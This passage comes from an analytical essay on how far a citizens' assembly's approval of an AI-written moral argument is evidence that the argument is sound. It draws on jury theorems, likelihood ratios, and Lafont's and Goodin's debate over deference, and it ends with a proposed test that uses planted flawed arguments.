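None of these studies gave an assembly a moral argument written by AI and compared its members with a control group. Lyu and colleagues tested AI's moral reasoning under controlled conditions, but each participant interacted with the chatbot alone. Members did deliberate in the Finnish and German trials, but on energy and local democracy, and AI helped them rather than supplying an argument for them to judge.

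The results cannot simply be added together, because discussion could make an argument either less persuasive or more so. Members might notice a flaw that each would have missed alone. Or a few members whom the argument had convinced might win over the rest of their table, as the Finnish supporters of immigration strengthened one another's views.

A direct test would give several groups the same witnesses and briefing papers, and give the AI's argument to a randomly chosen half of them. An information-only group would read the argument at home without deliberating. Members of a group influence one another, so comparing two assemblies would give little more than two observations, however many people sat in each. Using small citizens' juries would make enough groups affordable, though each would have less time to find flaws in the argument.

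## What an assembly's approval would show about an argument

If an assembly approved an AI-supplied argument, how much more should people outside the assembly believe it? The answer depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what it means for a moral argument to be right.

### Majorities and shared mistakes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, stated his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a yes-or-no question with one correct answer. If the members vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more reliable than any single member, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

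Suppose each of 99 members independently has a 55 percent chance of being right. On average about 54 will be right, and a majority needs 50. The number of correct votes has a standard deviation of about five, so the majority is wrong only when the count falls about one standard deviation or more below the average. That happens 16 percent of the time, so the majority is right 84 percent of the time.

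If the members hear one misleading argument that lowers each member's chance of being right to 45 percent, the majority is right only 16 percent of the time. The table gives the chance of a correct majority for groups of different sizes.

| Members | If each is right 55% of the time (%) | If each is right 45% of the time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 45 |
| 9 | 62 | 38 |
| 99 | 84 | 16 |
| 999 | 99.9 | 0.1 |

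A misleading argument therefore does more damage to a large group than to one person, even if it moves each member only slightly.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that a national electorate is practically infallible, which is hard to reconcile with Ireland's opposite votes on the Eighth Amendment in 1983 and 2018. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) denies that huge groups are infallible and traces the mistake to the theorem's assumptions. Votes are rarely independent, even when cast in secret, because voters have read and heard many of the same things.

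In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) argue that jurors who see the same evidence don't vote independently. If you know a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors voted to acquit, you would infer that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. If the votes were independent, the first ten would tell you nothing about the eleventh.

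In their model, the truth affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes. Each juror has a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to read the evidence correctly, but it doesn't make the evidence less likely to be misleading. The chance that the majority is right therefore cannot exceed the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

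Suppose the evidence misleads one time in five, and each of 99 members has a 55 percent chance of reading it properly. The majority would be right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent under Condorcet's assumptions. With 999 members it would be right 80 percent of the time, and adding more members would not improve on that.

The same limit applies to what an outsider can infer from a lopsided vote. Someone who is 50 percent confident in a conclusion, then learns that independent members voted for it 60 to 39, should become more than 98 percent confident in it. If the members shared evidence that misleads one time in five, that person should be 79 percent confident, and even a unanimous vote would raise their confidence only to 80 percent.

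Dietrich and List count everything the jurors are exposed to as evidence, including their discussions. In an assembly, that would include the briefing papers, the witnesses' testimony and much of the discussion at the tables. The 89 members who voted on whether to delete or replace the abortion clause had all heard the same barrister's advice, so each vote relied on an interpretation of that advice. An AI-supplied argument would also be shared evidence, and its author might have designed it to be persuasive.

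Discussion makes votes less independent, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it also tends to make individual members better judges, since they learn what others know.

### The likelihood ratio

An outsider who knows how often an assembly approves sound arguments and how often it approves unsound ones can learn something from its verdict without knowing how the members reached it. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.

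An assembly's approval multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by the ratio of the assembly's approval rate for sound arguments to its approval rate for unsound ones. Someone who thinks an argument is as likely to be sound as not starts with odds of 1 to 1. If the assembly approves 80 percent of sound arguments and 60 percent of unsound ones, the ratio is 4 to 3, so approval raises the odds to 4 to 3, a probability of 57 percent. If it approves 80 percent of sound arguments but only 20 percent of unsound ones, the ratio is 4 to 1 and the probability rises to 80 percent.

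A rejection can be interpreted the same way, using the percentages of sound and unsound arguments that the assembly rejects. The table adds a third reviewer, similar to the lay reader who is convinced by a well-made case nine times in ten, whether or not it is sound.

| Approves sound arguments (%) | Approves unsound arguments (%) | From 50%, after approval | From 50%, after rejection | From 10%, after approval |
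|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 57% | 33% | 13% |
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 90 | 90 | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The last column matters most for arguments from AI, because AI can produce so many of them. Suppose an AI system supplies 100 arguments for surprising moral conclusions and ten are sound. The better of the two assemblies would approve eight of the ten sound arguments and 18 of the 90 unsound ones, so fewer than a third of the arguments it approved would be sound.

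The approval rates for sound and unsound arguments would also change. Somebody who generates a thousand versions of an argument and submits the one test readers liked best will raise its chance of approval whether or not it is sound. As both rates approach 100 percent, their ratio approaches one and approval stops being evidence that an argument is sound. The experiments on political persuasion showed that AI developers already have the tools for this kind of selection.

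All these rates are invented for illustration. Nobody appears to have measured how often assemblies approve sound and unsound moral arguments. Research on assemblies has mostly measured how much participants' opinions changed, and neither rate can be calculated from that.

### What "sound" means for a moral argument

In logic, an argument is sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are all true. As with any other argument, a logician can check whether a moral argument's conclusion follows, and a researcher can check its factual premises, such as claims about how often assisted dying laws lead to abuse. But a moral conclusion also needs at least one moral premise, and people disagree about what could make such a premise true.

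*Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, calls the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption of all jury theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this does not require moral facts to exist independently of human beings. A society could have constructed them, as long as it did so before the group met. A jury theorem cannot apply if the group's own decision creates the right answer, because the group would then have had nothing to get right or wrong.

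Jürgen Habermas holds that agreement in discussion is part of what makes a moral claim right. Cristina Lafont, who has argued with him about this for decades, thinks agreement is a sign of rightness. She says in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) that his view leaves no room for people to agree and be mistaken. Even on Habermas's view, a majority vote among 99 people after a few weekends of discussion would fall well short of agreement.

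A more modest view is that an assembly reports considered judgement, meaning what people think after hearing the evidence and each other. On this view, an argument passes if an informed public would accept it. Members' votes can then be right or wrong about something definite, and an assembly looks much more reliable. If 60 percent of an informed public would accept an argument, a majority of a random sample of 99 people would accept it about 98 percent of the time, and a majority of a jury of 25 about 85 percent of the time. Self-selection would lower both figures.

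People who design assemblies often take a similar view. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, recommend citizens' juries for value dilemmas that have no clear right answer.

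A flawed argument can pass this test if it would persuade almost any informed public, and an assembly that approved it would be reporting considered judgement accurately. It helps to require that the public has also heard the best reply, but somebody has to find that reply, and a flaw that nobody has noticed will still get through. Somebody who wants to know whether it is wrong to have children wants more than a prediction of what other people would say.

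### Whether outsiders should follow the members

James Fishkin has made the best-known case for paying attention to considered judgement. A good random sample starts out with roughly the same opinions as the public, so its opinions after deliberating show what the public would think if everybody had the same information and chance to discuss the question. Fishkin thinks a government that wants to follow the public should prefer the majority view of people who have studied a question to the majority view of people who mostly haven't.

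Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, grants for the sake of argument that the sample is representative. She objects that deliberation is meant to change members' opinions, and once it has, they no longer resemble the public. She thinks supporters of mini-publics rely on two merits that undermine each other, a "filter" that improves opinions and a "mirror" that reflects the population. If the reason to trust members is that they have thought carefully, other groups may be better suited to the job, since organizers could add foreigners with useful knowledge or exclude people likely to be biased, as courts do when they pick juries. If the reason is that members are like everybody else, it applies only to the opinions they held before deliberation.

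Lafont also considers outsiders who disagree with the result. Members of the Irish assembly heard the same witnesses but divided on whether to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, so a voter who opposed abortion could not tell which group she would have ended up in. Asking her to adopt the majority's view is asking for what Lafont calls blind deference.

In her 2020 article, Lafont calls deference blind when a person has no reason to expect the decision to be the one she would have made herself. Someone who knows nothing about a technical subject can still sensibly defer to somebody who shares her aims and values, because she does have such a reason.

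Robert Goodin, one of the two researchers who studied the Australian jury, defends a middle course in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* (2020). He argues that deference is not blind if people use their own judgement to decide when, how far and to whom they defer. His example is a Deliberative Poll held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Many participants arrived opposed to having parliament elect the president by a two-thirds majority, which they saw as a politicians' republic. They came to prefer it to a direct election because only the political parties could run a nationwide campaign, so a direct election was more likely to produce a party politician. Goodin thinks viewers who learned this from a television report could reasonably have changed their minds too.

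The Australian example works partly because the reason is short and easy to check. Lafont argues that in such cases, people who examine the members' reasons and agree with them are trusting themselves rather than the mini-public. That is a good outcome for most political questions, but it is less satisfactory here, because the people who most need a review are those who cannot tell whether a polished argument is sound. A review that finds a flaw can help them, since they can examine the flaw once someone points it out. But when members approve an argument because they found nothing wrong with it, they have little to show outsiders, who have to take their word for it.

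Goodin's idea of deferring to a better-informed counterpart suggests a partial remedy. An outsider could look at the members who began with her opinion and see where they ended up. At the Irish Constitutional Convention, seven of the 11 survey respondents who had opposed same-sex marriage changed sides over the weekend. An opponent at home would learn more from that than from the overall vote, but she would still not learn much, because with 11 people the true share of opponents who would switch could be anywhere from about 31 to 89 percent. A useful figure would require many more members and surveys taken before the first speaker.

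Lafont objects to giving mini-publics the power to decide, but welcomes their use to challenge a settled majority. If a minority can show that a representative group came to share its view after hearing the evidence, others have a reason to reconsider the question, though not to treat it as closed. Bächtiger and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, object that such prompts to reconsider have little effect in polarized societies where people follow politics through partisan media.

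An assembly that reviewed arguments without deciding anything would fit Lafont's conditions quite well. Her dilemma about filters and mirrors would still apply, and its two sides match the two meanings of "sound". Random selection is essential if the members are reporting considered judgement, because the aim is then to learn what people in general would think. If they are looking for moral truth, random selection has to be justified by its results, and a panel of philosophers, nurses or judges might do better. Nobody knows whether it would, because no one has given the same arguments to both kinds of group and compared their mistakes.

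### Features of a test that could measure the ratio

The features below are inferences from evidence on assemblies and on persuasion. No study seems to have combined the two for a moral argument.

The most important part of a test would be arguments that the organizers know to be flawed, because without them the organizers could not estimate how often an assembly approves unsound arguments. Organizers can identify some flaws without an agreed answer to the moral question, such as a false statistic, or a word like "harm" used in two senses so that the conclusion does not follow. Twenty flawed arguments, spread over several small juries, would be enough to distinguish juries that approve 20 percent of them (about four) from juries that approve 60 percent (about 12). Flaws that organizers insert on purpose are probably easier to find than flaws that clever authors overlook, so the test would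 overstate the juries' ability to find flaws. Organizers would also have to tell members in advance that some arguments might be faulty, and explain the faults afterwards.

Researchers could test juries with pairs of opposing arguments without knowing where the flaw is. Half the juries would hear an argument for a conclusion, and the other half would hear an equally polished argument for its opposite. At most one of the two can be sound, so if most juries approve whichever argument they hear, their approval is weak evidence that an argument is sound. The experiment in Hong Kong, in which a chatbot made the same people more lenient about some acts and stricter about others, suggests that this is a real risk.

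Members should not know whether a person or an AI system wrote an argument. In the GPT-4 debates, people who believed their opponent was an AI agreed with their opponent more. Organizers could mix human and AI arguments, tell members that both kinds are included, and reveal who wrote each one after the vote. An argument from a source with a poor record still deserves lower starting confidence, but an outsider can adjust for that when setting the odds, and would count the source twice if members had already adjusted for it.

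A rival witness should also have time to prepare the best reply to every argument. In Druckman and Nelson's study, conversation alone did not protect groups from the influence of a one-sided article. If the witness uses AI to prepare, it should be a different system from the one that wrote the argument, because a system that missed a flaw while writing an argument may miss it again while attacking it.

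An information-only group would read the argument and the reply at home and then vote. The two groups should be compared by their mistakes, rather than by their opinions as is usual. If people at home approved as many planted arguments and as many sound ones as the jurors did, the meetings added nothing and a survey would be a cheaper check.

Dietrich and List's result is the reason for holding parallel assemblies, since a second assembly with new witnesses may escape an error that misled the first. If three assemblies, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 3, made independent mistakes and all approved an argument, confidence would rise from 50 percent to 70 percent, compared with 57 percent after one approval. This works only if the organizers are separate and do not share advisers, witnesses or briefing papers. Pop Stefanija and Heyman's study shows how much organizers can settle in advance.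 They convened about 20 Brussels residents to consider how an AI system should share out electricity during a shortage. The scenario already had software making the decision, and the researchers concluded that their format had narrowed the problem and discouraged other ways of looking at it. A second jury under the same organizers would probably have had the same limits.

Finally, organizers should have the members vote again some months later, when most of the argument's persuasive effect would probably have worn off. If approval of flawed arguments faded faster than approval of sound ones, the later vote would have the better likelihood ratio and should be the one that counts. If both faded equally, waiting would not change the ratio, and organizers could skip the second vote.

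### True conclusions that sound wrong

An assembly could look like an excellent check on moral arguments simply because its members distrust anything new. If only one in 20 arguments for startling moral conclusions is sound, an assembly that rejected all of them would be right 95 percent of the time but would miss every moral discovery.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a version of this difficulty "incredible truths". If a panel is asked whether the world will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees, most members will usually say no, because the evidence also fits many nearby figures. They will usually be right, but if the true figure is 2.3 degrees, most of them will be wrong. Assembly members judging an unfamiliar moral conclusion are in a similar position. They have good reason to doubt it beforehand, and that reason is just as strong in the rare case where the conclusion is true.

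Suppose a jury approves only 30 percent of sound arguments for unfamiliar conclusions, and 10 percent of unsound ones. Its approval is still informative, since a likelihood ratio of 3 raises confidence that an argument is sound from 50 to 75 percent. Its rejection is very weak evidence and lowers confidence only from 50 to 44 percent, because the jury rejects 70 percent of sound arguments as well as 90 percent of unsound ones. People who used such a jury as a check could act on its approvals, with the usual caution, but should not treat a rejected argument as refuted.

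Organizers would also learn more from a rejection if members voted on each step of the argument as well as on the conclusion. An assembly can accept every premise and still reject the conclusion. For example, 99 members might vote on an argument with two premises. A third of them accept both premises and therefore the conclusion. Another third accept only the first premise, and the rest accept only the second, so both of these groups reject the conclusion. The assembly then accepts each premise by 66 votes to 33 and rejects the conclusion by the same margin.

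Whether to trust the votes on the premises or the vote on the conclusion depends on which the members judge better. If they are good at assessing the separate steps, the majorities for the premises are a reason to accept a conclusion that most of them dislike. If they are better at sensing that a conclusion is wrong than at finding the faulty step, as Alexander suspects most people often are, the vote on the conclusion is the better guide. Planted arguments could also help settle this, since organizers could compare how many of the flaws members caught in each kind of vote.

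Recording separate votes on an argument's premises and its conclusion would be useful to the people who lost. Jurors in an eighteenth-century port that depended on the slave trade might have agreed that it is wrong to treat people as cattle, and that the trade did so, and still have voted against abolition. The separate votes would have shown the abolitionists that the jurors already accepted their premises, which a vote on the conclusion alone would not have recorded. They could then have asked the jurors why they refused the conclusion.
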